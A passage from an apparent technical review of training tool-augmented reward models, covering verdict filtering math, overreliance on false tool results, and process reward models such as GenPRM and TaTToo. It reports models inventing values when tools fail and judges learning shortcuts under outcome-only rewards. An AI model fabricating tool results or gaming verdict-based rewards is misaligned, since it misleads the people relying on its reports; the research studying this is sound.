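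Swapping one weather word for another is also about the easiest version of such a test. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) varied how much reasoning separated a tool's output from the answer. Models were almost always right when the output stated the conclusion, and every model's accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers reversed that conclusion. When the tool gave measurements instead of a conclusion, a single elementary step of reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 43 points. A judge could pass the "Sunny" test and still misuse a page of search results, as Themis did with supply-side economics.

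Results from other tool-using models suggest that models rarely ignore tool outputs outright, at least for simple lookups. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes 750 tasks in which the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model has probably memorized. Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool and then ignored its result in less than 6% of tasks. The exceptions were two older Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters (11%) and one with 8 billion (30%). Most models failed far more often by not making a valid call. The smaller Llama's result is relevant here because Themis starts from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

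Models seem to heed tool results less in longer tasks. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), researchers changed details in a patient's chart that models could read only through a tool. All six models called the tool seven or eight times per case on average and retrieved the same information. But the best model scored 0.273 on the study's measure of responsiveness to the changes, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.050.

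### Following a tool that is wrong

If a reward model passes the swap test because its verdict follows whatever the tool returns, it will also follow a false result. Li and colleagues count this behavior as success in the "Sunny" test because they treat the new observation as the truth. In ordinary use, it would be a mistake if the weather service were wrong.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models passed on false tool results. They altered web search results, summaries written by another language model, and the numbers printed by a code interpreter. When the false content was plausible, models used it in their final answers 68.0% of the time for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code. Some of this reliance is reasonable, since people use tools to find out what they don't know. But the rates remained high, at 56.4%,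 26.8% and 33.5%, on questions a model had already answered correctly without the tool.

Models often accepted a false tool result even when they noticed the error. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models had accepted a false number from the code interpreter. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these cases for one model and 96% for the other, and in most of them it also contained the correct value. A judge can therefore raise the right objection in its rationale and still give the wrong verdict.

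The models in these experiments answered questions rather than scoring someone else's answers. A judge has one more piece of evidence, because the answer it is scoring may disagree with the tool. But either one could be wrong, so the judge can't tell from the disagreement alone which to doubt.

A second call helps only if its result is better. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave data-analysis agents false tool results, which lowered task success by 26 to 39 percentage points. Retrying helped when only one result was false, but when the tool kept returning false results, agents checked and then adopted the wrong answer. Likewise, a judge that left a stanza out of its copy of the eucalyptus poem would get the same low count from a second call unless it compared the copy with the original.

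Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on successful search traces, including some that resisted false results, but only one of the models became less likely to accept false results. The share that Qwen3-30B accepted fell from 83.1% to 78.6%. For GPT-OSS-20B it rose from 68.8% to 78.6%, and for Gemma-4-31B from 67.2% to 71.6%. All three also became less accurate when the search results were correct. Training on pairs of responses, with the one that resisted the false result marked as better, reduced acceptance in all three models, but by no more than 4.7 points.

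Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls worked somewhat better for the code interpreter. Across six models, it cut the acceptance of false numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no change in accuracy when the tool was right.

### When the tool returns nothing

To prepare Themis for outages, training randomly removes 1% of observations, but this affects few traces. If each of TARA's 13,604 training items supplies two traces, each pass through the data removes about 270 observations, only about ten of them from the Weather task.

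What the model learns from a missing observation depends on the rest of the trace. Suppose the humidity reading disappears but the rationale still reads "The tool reports 64% and the answer gives 41%". The rationale loss then trains Themis to state a tool result it can't see. The rationale would have to change too for the model to learn to cope with an outage, as in the "Standard Mandarin" trace, where the rationale mentions the error and rejects the answer for another reason. Li and colleagues don't say whether they rewrote the rationales of traces that lost their observations at random.

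The ranking loss for such a pair doesn't change either, so it still rewards a higher score for the right answer. With no reading to compare, the model can achieve that only from memory or from cues in the wording. At 1% the effect is probably small, but it encourages the model to rely on those instead of the tool.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that models often invent a value when a tool returns nothing usable. Whether they did so depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signaled the failure. A reward model therefore needs practice with both explicit error messages and blank observations. The study's most effective prompts gave the model something specific to report instead of an answer. Themis has no such option because its last layer always produces a score, even when the tool returns nothing.

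## What filtering by the correct verdict selects

TARA's filter checks only the form of a trace. Many later pipelines also keep only traces with the correct verdict, as Xu and colleagues did for one version of TIR-Judge. This is easy to add because the preference data already contain the labels. But a judge choosing between two answers can often pick the right one for a bad reason, so the filter can keep unsound traces even though it is meant to select sound ones.

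### The filter as a formula

Take an item x (a prompt with its answers) and its label ℓ. A teacher writes a trace τ with probability p(τ | x), and the trace ends in the verdict v(τ). The filter keeps the trace if v(τ) = ℓ, so the kept traces follow the distribution

p(τ | x, v(τ) = ℓ) = p(τ | x) · 1[v(τ) = ℓ] / P(v = ℓ | x).

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the share of the teacher's traces for this item that reach the correct verdict. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the student to make the kept traces as probable as possible, so the student learns to judge as the teacher does when the teacher reaches the correct verdict.

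The filter keeps every trace with the correct verdict, regardless of how the trace reached it. So if 30% of a teacher's traces contain a search that has no effect on accuracy, 30% of the kept traces will too.

Some developers have the student write its own traces and then train it on those that pass. In that case the first training step is also a step of reinforcement learning. Let the reward R(τ) be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The policy gradient, the basic tool of reinforcement learning, gives the direction in which the average reward rises fastest:

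∇ E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) ∇ log f(τ)].

The average is over traces the model generates, and f(τ) is the probability the model gives to the parts of the trace it wrote. Wrong traces have a reward of 0 and add nothing to the average, while each correct trace has a reward of 1 and contributes ∇ log f(τ), the supervised gradient on a kept trace. At the first step, the reinforcement learning and supervised gradients therefore differ only by a constant factor, because supervised training divides by the number of kept traces instead of all traces. From the second step on, their directions differ too, because the weights have changed and supervised training keeps using the old traces. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also lower the probability of wrong traces, whereas the filter only drops them.

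Since log f(τ) is a sum over tokens, the reward gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to the decisive tool call, a redundant second call or the rationale. Filtering by the correct verdict would keep Themis's fight-or-flight trace, because its low score matched the label. That trace contains an empty search query, so training on it would make such queries more likely.

The same holds for any training signal that depends only on verdicts. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that two judges who are equally likely to reach the correct verdict earn the same average reward, even if their reasons have nothing in common.

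### How much the filter can improve the mix

Suppose a share q of the teacher's traces are sound. A sound trace gets the right verdict with probability s and an unsound one with probability g. (A sound trace can still be wrong, for example if its check is valid but misses a second fault.) The filter keeps qs of all traces as sound ones and (1 − q)g as unsound ones, so

sound share after filtering = qs / (qs + (1 − q)g).

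Before filtering, the odds that a trace is sound are q / (1 − q). Filtering multiplies these odds by s/g, which can't exceed 1/g because s is at most 1.

If q = 0.6, s = 0.95 and g = 0.6, the filter keeps sound traces equal to 57% of the original set and unsound traces equal to 24%. The sound share therefore rises only from 60% to about 70%. If the teacher's sound traces always reached the correct verdict (s = 1), it would rise to 71%. The improvement depends almost entirely on g, the chance that an unsound trace reaches the correct verdict, and with two possible answers even a coin toss gives a g of 0.5.

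The table applies the formula to some variants, all starting from a mix that is 60% sound.

| What the filter requires | Sound traces that pass | Unsound traces that pass | Sound share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice between two answers | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| The same, with 10% of labels wrong | 86% | 58% | 69% |
| Right choice in both answer orders | 90% | 36% | 79% |
| Right choice among four answers, unsound traces guessing at random | 95% | 25% | 85% |
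| Five right step verdicts in a row | 77% | 8% | 94% |

Wrong labels barely change the overall figure, but only 16% of the traces kept for mislabeled items are sound. On these items the filter keeps traces that reach the wrong answer, which 5% of sound traces do, compared with 40% of unsound ones. How many labels are wrong depends on their source. TIR-Judge's roughly 26,000 preference pairs combine human choices with labels from programs that check whether a response follows an instruction or matches a known solution. The programs' labels should contain fewer errors.

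The third row concerns judges that favor an answer because of its position, whether first or second. The developer runs the judge twice, swapping the answers between runs, and keeps the traces only if both verdicts are right. The 79% figure assumes that the two traces for an item are either both sound or both unsound and that, given this, their errors are independent. If soundness varied at random between runs, the second verdict would provide no evidence about the first trace, and the share would stay at 70%. It would also stay near 70% if unsound traces always repeated their verdict, as they do when a judge prefers the longer answer, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths.

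In practice, judges do repeat errors. Sun and colleagues tested a trained judge based on Qwen3-8B on human preference pairs in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times for 81.4% of pairs and the right verdict both times for 62.9%, so it was wrong both times for 18.5%. Its accuracy was about 72% in each order, so if its errors were independent, it would have been wrong both times for only about 8%. Wrong labels and very hard pairs may explain part of the excess. Either way, 79% is best read as an upper estimate for this filter.

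With four answers, a random guess passes the filter a quarter of the time. If unsound traces guessed at random, 85% of the kept traces would be sound, compared with 74% when there are two answers. But unsound traces don't usually guess at random. If they prefer long answers, and that preference finds the best of four 40% of the time, 78% of the kept traces are sound.

The last row assumes that a teacher judges five steps of a solution and that its errors on them are independent. The filter then keeps only 0.6⁵, or 8%, of unsound traces, but it also discards 23% of the sound ones. Assuming independence again favors the filter, since a trace that marks every step "correct" without checking passes whenever the solution contains no mistake. The filter is much stricter on flawed solutions, where the trace has to find the error.

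### What happens to hard items

Filtering also shifts the mix of traces toward easy items, because it removes more traces from hard ones. Suppose 80% of the traces for an easy item are sound but only 20% for a hard one, with s and g as before. The teacher then gets the right verdict 88% of the time on the easy item and 67% on the hard one. Of the traces that are kept, 86% are sound for the easy item but only 28% for the hard one.

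Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and discarded the pair if all eight verdicts disagreed with its label. This can remove mislabeled pairs, but it also removes pairs that the teachers consistently misjudge, so the student is never trained on an example of how to judge them.

More attempts can recover items that the verdict filter would otherwise drop. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, a 2026 study, first takes one trace per item from each of two models. If a trace fails the filter, the smaller model gets 32 more attempts and the larger one gets eight. This improves coverage, but partly through lucky guesses. If unsound traces reach the correct verdict 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight passes is 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%. A teacher that can't judge an item will therefore nearly always contribute a training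 example with the correct verdict and unsound reasoning.

### Filters that require several right verdicts

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on what a filter selects. The experiment uses ThinkPRM, a text-only process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, not only the whole. ThinkPRM learns by supervised fine-tuning on critiques of mathematical solutions. An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the critiques. The solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong.

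Khalifa and colleagues compared two filters for critiques. The step filter kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. The outcome filter kept a critique only if its verdict on the last step agreed with whether the solution's final answer was correct. The step filter left 65,000 critiques and the outcome filter 128,000. The researchers trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used the resulting verifiers in beam search, which builds a solution step by step and continues from the highest-scoring partial solutions. The verifier trained on the outcome-filtered set was substantially worse, despite having almost twice as many examples.

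If nearly all the critiques that passed the step filter also passed the outcome filter, about half of the outcome-filtered critiques contained at least one step verdict that people disagreed with. The model would then have learned to imitate those wrong verdicts. The test somewhat favors the step filter, because beam search relies on step scores. Outcome filtering might do less harm to a judge that gives a single verdict on a finished answer. A critique can also match every step label and still give bad reasons, and Khalifa and colleagues note that spurious critiques may remain in their data. GenPRM, which checks solution steps by running code, was also trained on examples filtered by step labels.

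Human step labels are expensive and exist mainly for mathematics. As a substitute, some preference datasets label different qualities of an answer separately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use such labels in *VR-Thinker* to train a reward model for generated videos. A video takes up so much of a model's input that a reward model normally sees only a few frames. VR-Thinker can use a tool to fetch more when those frames aren't enough to decide which video is better.

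GPT-4o wrote the example traces for VR-Thinker's first round of fine-tuning. A trace was kept only if it followed the prescribed format and its verdicts, both overall and on every dimension, matched the labels exactly. The student then wrote traces for a larger set of videos, and those that passed the same filter became the data for a second round. Both rounds excluded the tool's output from the loss.

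An overall verdict has three possible values: the first video, the second, or a tie. Also checking the verdicts on d dimensions gives 3^(d+1) combinations, so with three dimensions a random guess passes once in 81 attempts instead of once in three. The real gain is smaller because verdicts on different dimensions are correlated. A judge that picks the same video overall and on every dimension will pass whenever that video does win on all counts. VR-Thinker reached 82.3% on GenAI-Bench, a test of video preferences, but that score reflects the frame tool and three stages of training as well as the filter.

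### How often right verdicts rest on wrong reasons

Benchmark accuracy isn't enough to determine g, because it counts correct verdicts from both sound and unsound traces. Several studies in 2026 instead measured the share of correct verdicts that came with unsound reasoning. For the items tested, this is the share of the training set that would be unsound after filtering by verdict.

In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. One answer is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points. The other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge picks the first, which is the correct choice, but its reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan.

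To count such cases, Lai and colleagues compared each judge's rationale with a reference rationale and checked whether it named the decisive reason. These are some of their results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences about chat, code and science answers:

| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with a mismatched rationale |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
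| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Accuracy varies by less than six points, while the share of mismatched rationales varies tenfold. A developer who picks a teacher by its accuracy would have little reason to avoid RRM-32B, but filtering its traces by verdict would leave a training set in which most rationales are mismatched.

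Gemini 3 Pro's own figure is suspect because the model also wrote the reference rationales and did the grading. The percentages for the other models are probably somewhat too high, because a rationale that gives a good reason other than the reference's also counts as a mismatch. For the two benchmarks without human comments, Gemini could see the label when it wrote the references, so they may contain invented justifications, which was also a concern with TARA.

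Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, avoid some of these problems by comparing rationales with comments that people wrote. They find flawed critiques behind 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. On mathematics problems with a free-form answer, correct answers almost never came from flawed reasoning. They explain the difference with the same reasoning that underlies the formula, which is that few wrong derivations end in the right number, while any reason can end in "the first answer is better". Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a preference pair can't be rewritten as a free-form question.

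A tool would prevent some of these unsound traces. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for short advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly prefers answer B, partly because it is headed "Under 100 Characters", but never counts the characters. The larger model o3 checks the length and finds that answer A breaks the limit. A verdict filter would keep both traces because both reach the correct verdict.

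Bad reasons also matter when a reward model is used to train another model. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter chat model with two about equally accurate reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the chat model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Across a handful of reward models, the correlation between HelpSteer3 accuracy and the quality of the resulting chat model was 0.37. Counting a verdict as correct only if its rationale also matched raised the correlation to 0.95, though a correlation over so few models is easy to overstate.

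### When outcome labels improve the checking

Verdicts may still be a useful guide to reasoning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) obtained good step-by-step checkers from outcome labels alone. In their method, TIPS, a model reasons about a mathematical solution, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on this final verdict and is applied to every token in the response.

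With 3,200 labeled solutions, step verdicts improved on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100, and the score of the version trained for long reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. ThinkPRM, with 14 billion parameters, scored 59.1 in the same comparison, but it starts from an older model, so the difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats filtered examples.

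Fan and colleagues support the result with a bound from information theory. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true status of each step, D the true status of the whole solution, and h the model's internal state before it starts to write. If the final verdict has error rate e, then

I(Z; Y | h) ≥ H(D | h) − H_b(e) − H(D | Y, h).

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the steps beyond what h already contains. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the outcome is before any reasoning, the second is the binary entropy of the error rate, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain if every step's status were known. If two outcomes are equally likely before any reasoning (1 bit), the error rate is 10% (0.47 bits) and the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

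This bound is weaker than it sounds. If the steps determine the outcome, reasoning that consists only of "the answer is wrong" already carries information about the steps, because it implies that at least one of them is bad. Such reasoning would satisfy the bound without locating the error, so the case for TIPS depends on its experiments.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting whether a solution was right, but its step verdicts peaked early and then got worse. A version of the model with additional training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before labeling, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output its labels directly. Gains were also smaller on records of tool-using agents, averaging between 2.5 and 5.4 points. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, in which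 case no single step is clearly wrong.

The same signal works here but leaves many unsound traces in a filtered dataset, perhaps partly because a filter selects once from a fixed set of traces, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly samples, selects and updates the model. In the simple model above, each round multiplies the odds of sound traces by s/g. If the student reproduced the selected mix perfectly and s and g stayed fixed, five rounds would raise the sound share from 60% to 94%.

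If g is larger than s, repeated rounds lower the sound share instead. For example, if careful fact-checking agrees with human preferences 70% of the time and favoring long, polished answers agrees 75% of the time, five rounds would lower the sound share from 60% to 52%. Checking the steps is usually the best way to predict the outcome in mathematics, but with human preferences a shortcut can do as well or better, and it is easier to learn.

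Results on preference data fit this account. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* breaks human comments into separate reasons and measures the share a judge recovers. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone lowered that share from 25% to 21%. The proportion of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues found that outcome-only training improved Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but raised the share of right verdicts with mismatched rationales from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share hardly changed for the 8-billion-parameter version.

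A study of chess fits less neatly, since chess moves have objectively good reasons. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught Qwen3-8B to compare candidate moves by estimating the chance of winning with each. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then raised its rate of finding the best move from 21% to 53%, but its estimates got worse, and it chose the move it had rated highest in 72% of positions, down from 96%. They saw a similar decline in grade-school mathematics. These models were solving problems, though, while those of Fan and colleagues were checking solutions. A solver can find a good move or number without writing an accurate analysis, whereas the obvious way for a checker to find a mistake is to read the steps in front of it.

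### Checking the evidence as well as the verdict

A tool-augmented trace is easier to audit than free text because part of it comes from outside the model. In the humidity example, a program can confirm that the weather service returned the 64% in the rationale. Kim and colleagues apply similar checks to chess, where their model outputs its claims in a fixed format and a program compares them with the rules and a chess engine. Rewarding accurate claims along with good moves kept the accuracy at 54% and brought the model's agreement with its own ratings to 98%.

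Datasets with manufactured wrong answers allow another easy test. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes an evaluation in which every wrong answer contains a planted error, and a rationale counts as right only if it names that error. A rationale gets no credit for saying generally that the other answer is more accurate, or for finding a different fault. Much of TARA would suit this test, since its pipeline derived most of the wrong answers from right ones. A filter could require the rationale to mention the altered part.

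For documents, *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* takes the traces that pass the verdict filter and keeps, for each item, the one whose quotations best match the source. This removes invented quotations, but a real quotation that is irrelevant to the verdict can still score well.

*OpenVisTool* (2026), which builds examples of tool use for questions about images, tests relevance more directly. After checking the final answer, it gives another model only the tool calls and their outputs, without the teacher's reasoning or answer. It keeps the trace if they increase how often that model answers the question correctly by at least a set margin. For a reward model, this test should filter out the irrelevant search on supply-side economics, but it would not filter out a false observation that happens to support the right verdict. For example, the mistaken count of 250 for the eucalyptus poem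 would help another model conclude that the poem is too short.

Most remaining faults lie in how the rationale uses the evidence, and developers generally use another language model to catch them. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) filters examples for tool-using agents by first discarding traces with failed calls. A language model then checks whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the agent interpreted intermediate results correctly, and a trace stays only if it passes a majority of several such checks. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a model gives separate verdicts on whether an agent's answer is good, whether it is faithful to the tool results, and whether those results were sufficient. An honest report that the tools failed gets credit only for faithfulness.

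*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested how well models judge critiques, using 49 that the researchers had labeled by hand. When asked directly whether a critique was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human comment, agreement rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small and the models are no longer the best available, but the gap between the two methods is large. A filter that uses a model to check whether reasoning is sound may need a human-written reason to compare against, and most preference datasets have none.

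Sun and colleagues try to do without one. Their system, DeCert, breaks a rationale into individual claims and scores it from 0 to 1 on whether the evidence supports the claims, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether together they justify the verdict. A separate model lists the important differences without seeing any rationale. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a rationale that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63. Traces with the right verdict always rank above traces with the wrong one, and the score ranks traces that have the same verdict.

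That last step recovers information that verdict filtering discards. If all eight judgments of a pair are right, a verdict filter treats them as equally good examples. DeCert takes the best and the worst and trains the judge to prefer the best. Adding about 3,000 such comparisons to outcome-only training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. The share rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between answers, and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, which has harder reasoning questions.

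Reinforcement learning gives similar gains when the reward requires a good rationale as well as a correct verdict. With this change, Lai and colleagues reduced the share of mismatched rationales from their 14-billion-parameter judge to 29.2%, and its accuracy rose slightly. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model of the same size scored 79.1% on JudgeBench when the two rewards were multiplied, compared with 70.0% when only the verdict was rewarded. When only the rationale was rewarded, the judge wrote reasons that matched the human ones but gave verdicts that contradicted them.

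The evidence for plain imitation is weaker. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned each judge on the top-scoring trace for each pair, then trained it on comparisons between better and worse traces. On HelpSteer3, the fine-tuning raised the both-orders accuracy of a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B from 45.2% to 54.1%, but that of the Qwen3-8B judge only from 53.6% to 53.8%. Qwen3-8B had written five of the eight candidate traces, so it may have had less to learn from copying the best of them. Training on comparisons then raised the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy to 62.9%.

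## Examples that check a solution step by step with code

ThinkPRM did much better when its training traces had to be right about every step of a solution, but that filter needs a label for every step, and human step labels are rare. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GenPRM, a process reward model that runs Python to check each step, on labels that a program estimated. They used only supervised fine-tuning, on 23,000 examples that all come from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics.

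### Estimating a label for each step

A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote up to 2,048 solutions per problem, each in numbered steps. Zhao and colleagues kept only the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had another small model finish it between 32 and 128 times. The step's Monte Carlo score, or MC, is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer.

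The simplest rule calls a step correct if its score is above 0. But many wrong steps pass, since a continuation can still reach the right answer after a mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore look at how much a step changes the score:

P_t = (MC after step t) / (MC before step t).

A step counts as correct if the ratio P_t is at least 0.8. Suppose 60% of continuations from before step 3 succeed, and 30% of those from after it do. The ratio is 0.5, so step 3 counts as wrong, although the simple rule would accept it. If the success rate is still 30% after step 4, that step's ratio is 1 and it counts as correct, even if it builds on the mistake. Once the success rate reaches 0, all later steps count as wrong.

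On ProcessBench, the ratio rule scored 75.2 with a threshold of 0.8 and 72.3 with a threshold of 1, compared with 73.2 for the simple rule. Sampling noise probably explains why the threshold of 1 did worst. If a harmless step leaves the true share at 50%, and each estimate uses 64 continuations, the ratio falls below 1 nearly half the time and below 0.8 about one time in ten. Zhao and colleagues say they relaxed the threshold because of these ProcessBench results, so the advantage of 0.8 may be slightly overstated.

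### From analysis to program to judgment

The teacher, QwQ-32B, writes an analysis of each step and a Python program to check it. The program runs, its output is added to the trace, and QwQ-32B continues writing until it reaches a judgment of "Yes" or "No". After training, GenPRM does the same, and its probability of writing "Yes" is the step's score.

Sometimes the code's output contradicts QwQ-32B's analysis, and the model corrects itself. These traces are useful for teaching the student to accept a tool's result over its own analysis, but the student also learns to write the mistaken analysis along with the correction.

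The consensus filter compares QwQ-32B's judgments with the estimated labels and discards the whole solution if they differ on even one step. It removes about 51% of the data, but the share of bad labels could be much smaller. If the two sources disagreed at random on one step in ten, the filter would discard 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, of seven-step solutions and 72% of twelve-step solutions. Long solutions therefore become scarcer in the training set.

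Ordinary verdict filtering assumes the label is correct and discards traces that disagree with it. Here the label is also an estimate, so the filter removes wrong labels as well as bad traces. If the label and the trace's verdict are each wrong on about 10% of steps, independently, they agree on the right label for 81% of steps and on the wrong one for 1%. Only 1.2% of the agreed labels are then wrong. In practice the errors will overlap more, because both sources can miss a subtle mistake that rarely changes the final answer.

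Zhao and colleagues compared labeling rules, but they did not train a version without the filter. Better evidence for the filter comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which proposed this kind of filtering. Reward models trained on labels from sampling alone did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Requiring sampling and the judge to agree improved performance and made better use of the data. Those reward models wrote no reasoning and used no tools, so the experiment tests the filter's effect on labels but not on traces.

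### What the code adds in mathematics

Zhao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM on parts of its traces, and switched off parts of its reasoning at test time. These are the ProcessBench scores, with eight sampled judgments per step for every version that writes something before its verdict:

| Training examples contain | Before its verdict, the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Writes nothing | 60.0 |
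| Code | Writes code without running it | 64.2 |
| Code | Writes and runs code | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Writes an analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Writes and runs code | 66.5 |
| Analysis and code | Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Writes an analysis and code without running it | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code | Writes an analysis, then writes and runs code | 80.5 |

Written analysis accounts for most of the improvement. Adding code to it brings another 1.7 points, of which only 0.6 depend on running the program. That 0.6-point difference could be chance. Running the program helps more when the model has no written analysis, adding about five points.

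The comparison may slightly understate the tool's benefit. The filter used judgments that QwQ-32B produced from input that included the program's output, so code could have helped select the examples for the version trained on analysis alone. Even so, a developer building a reward model for competition mathematics could leave out the interpreter and lose very little.

### What reward models miss in tables

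Code should help more when a step depends on finding a cell in a large table or adding up a column. In *TATTOO*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built TaTToo, a process reward model for such problems, after a pilot study of what existing ones miss. In the pilot, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each question in TableBench, a set of 886 questions about tables. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model without tools, then picked one answer per question.

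Experts classified 500 of the wrong picks. They attributed 47.7% to table retrieval, meaning the answer used the wrong part of the table, and 34.3% to errors in reading or calculating with the retrieved content. Only 12.0% were reasoning errors unrelated to the table. These shares are a little uncertain because the error types that Zou and colleagues list under retrieval add up to 49.8%. Some questions may also have had no right answer among the 32, in which case the reward model could not have picked correctly.

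One question asked for the average prominence of mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that are at least 3,000 meters high. A step in the answer looked up the country and elevation columns but not the prominence column, and the reward model marked that step correct.

A swap test is stronger evidence than the error counts. In 500 responses, Zou and colleagues replaced the retrieved part of the table with a random part of the same table. The distribution of the reward model's scores hardly changed, so the model seems to have scored how the step read without checking whether the data fitted the question.

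Another problem is that a solution often retrieves data at the start but uses it many steps later, and the model writing the solution gives little attention to text that far back. Repeating the retrieved data directly before the step that used it led the reward model to choose better answers.

### Tool calls added to finished explanations

Zou and colleagues made training examples by having strong models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1, answer questions from four table datasets several times each. People and language models removed poor or incomplete solutions but kept both right and wrong ones.

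A language model then judged each step and explained its judgment. For a retrieval step, it checked whether the solution had picked out the right part of the table. For a step that used retrieved data, the researchers put that data before the explanation. If the solution had retrieved the wrong part of the table, they replaced it with the right one by hand. DeepSeek-R1 judged the steps that didn't involve the table.

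Wherever an explanation did a calculation or read a cell, Zou and colleagues then replaced that passage with a tool call and its real output. Python or SQL did the calculations, and lookup tools fetched rows, columns and cells. For example, a line of code replaced a column sum that had been worked out in writing. This produced about 60,000 examples.

This order of work carries a risk that GenPRM's doesn't. QwQ-32B reads the program's output before it judges a step, whereas TaTToo's labels and explanations were written before any tool ran. If the language model had added a column wrongly and therefore rejected a correct step, the inserted code would return the right total, but the trace would still label the step incorrect. Training on that trace would teach the student to disregard the tool. Zou and colleagues don't mention checking for such conflicts, though a program could find many of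 them by comparing each output with the number it replaced.

### Imitation alone, and what reinforcement learning added

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples, then continued with reinforcement learning. With the weights from their best-known setting, the reward for each step is

s = 1[label correct] + 0.8 log p + 1[tool output used correctly],

where p is the probability that the model gives to the true label. A confident correct verdict (p = 0.9) earns 1.92 if the explanation makes proper use of a tool's output and 0.92 if it doesn't. Using the tool well is thus worth as much as getting the label right.

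The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 32 candidates. A majority vote picks the most common answer and needs no reward model.

| Selection method | Numerical reasoning | Fact checking | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.5% | 77.4% | 26.1% |
| GenPRM, 32 billion parameters | 74.2% | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| TaTToo, supervised stage only | 73.7% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
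| With reinforcement learning, standard rule-based reward | 73.1% | 75.8% | 28.6% |
| With reinforcement learning, no reward for tool use | 74.6% | 76.3% | 30.3% |
| With reinforcement learning, full reward | 78.1% | 82.0% | 34.3% |

After imitation alone, TaTToo was clearly useful for numerical questions. For data analysis it was no better than a majority vote, and for fact checking it was worse, which also held with 4, 8 or 16 candidates. Average accuracy over all these settings and the three tasks rose from 56.5% after imitation to 62.3% after reinforcement learning with the full reward. (The paper's text gives 72.3% and 78.5%, which don't fit its table.) Without the reward for tool use, the average reached only 58.4%.

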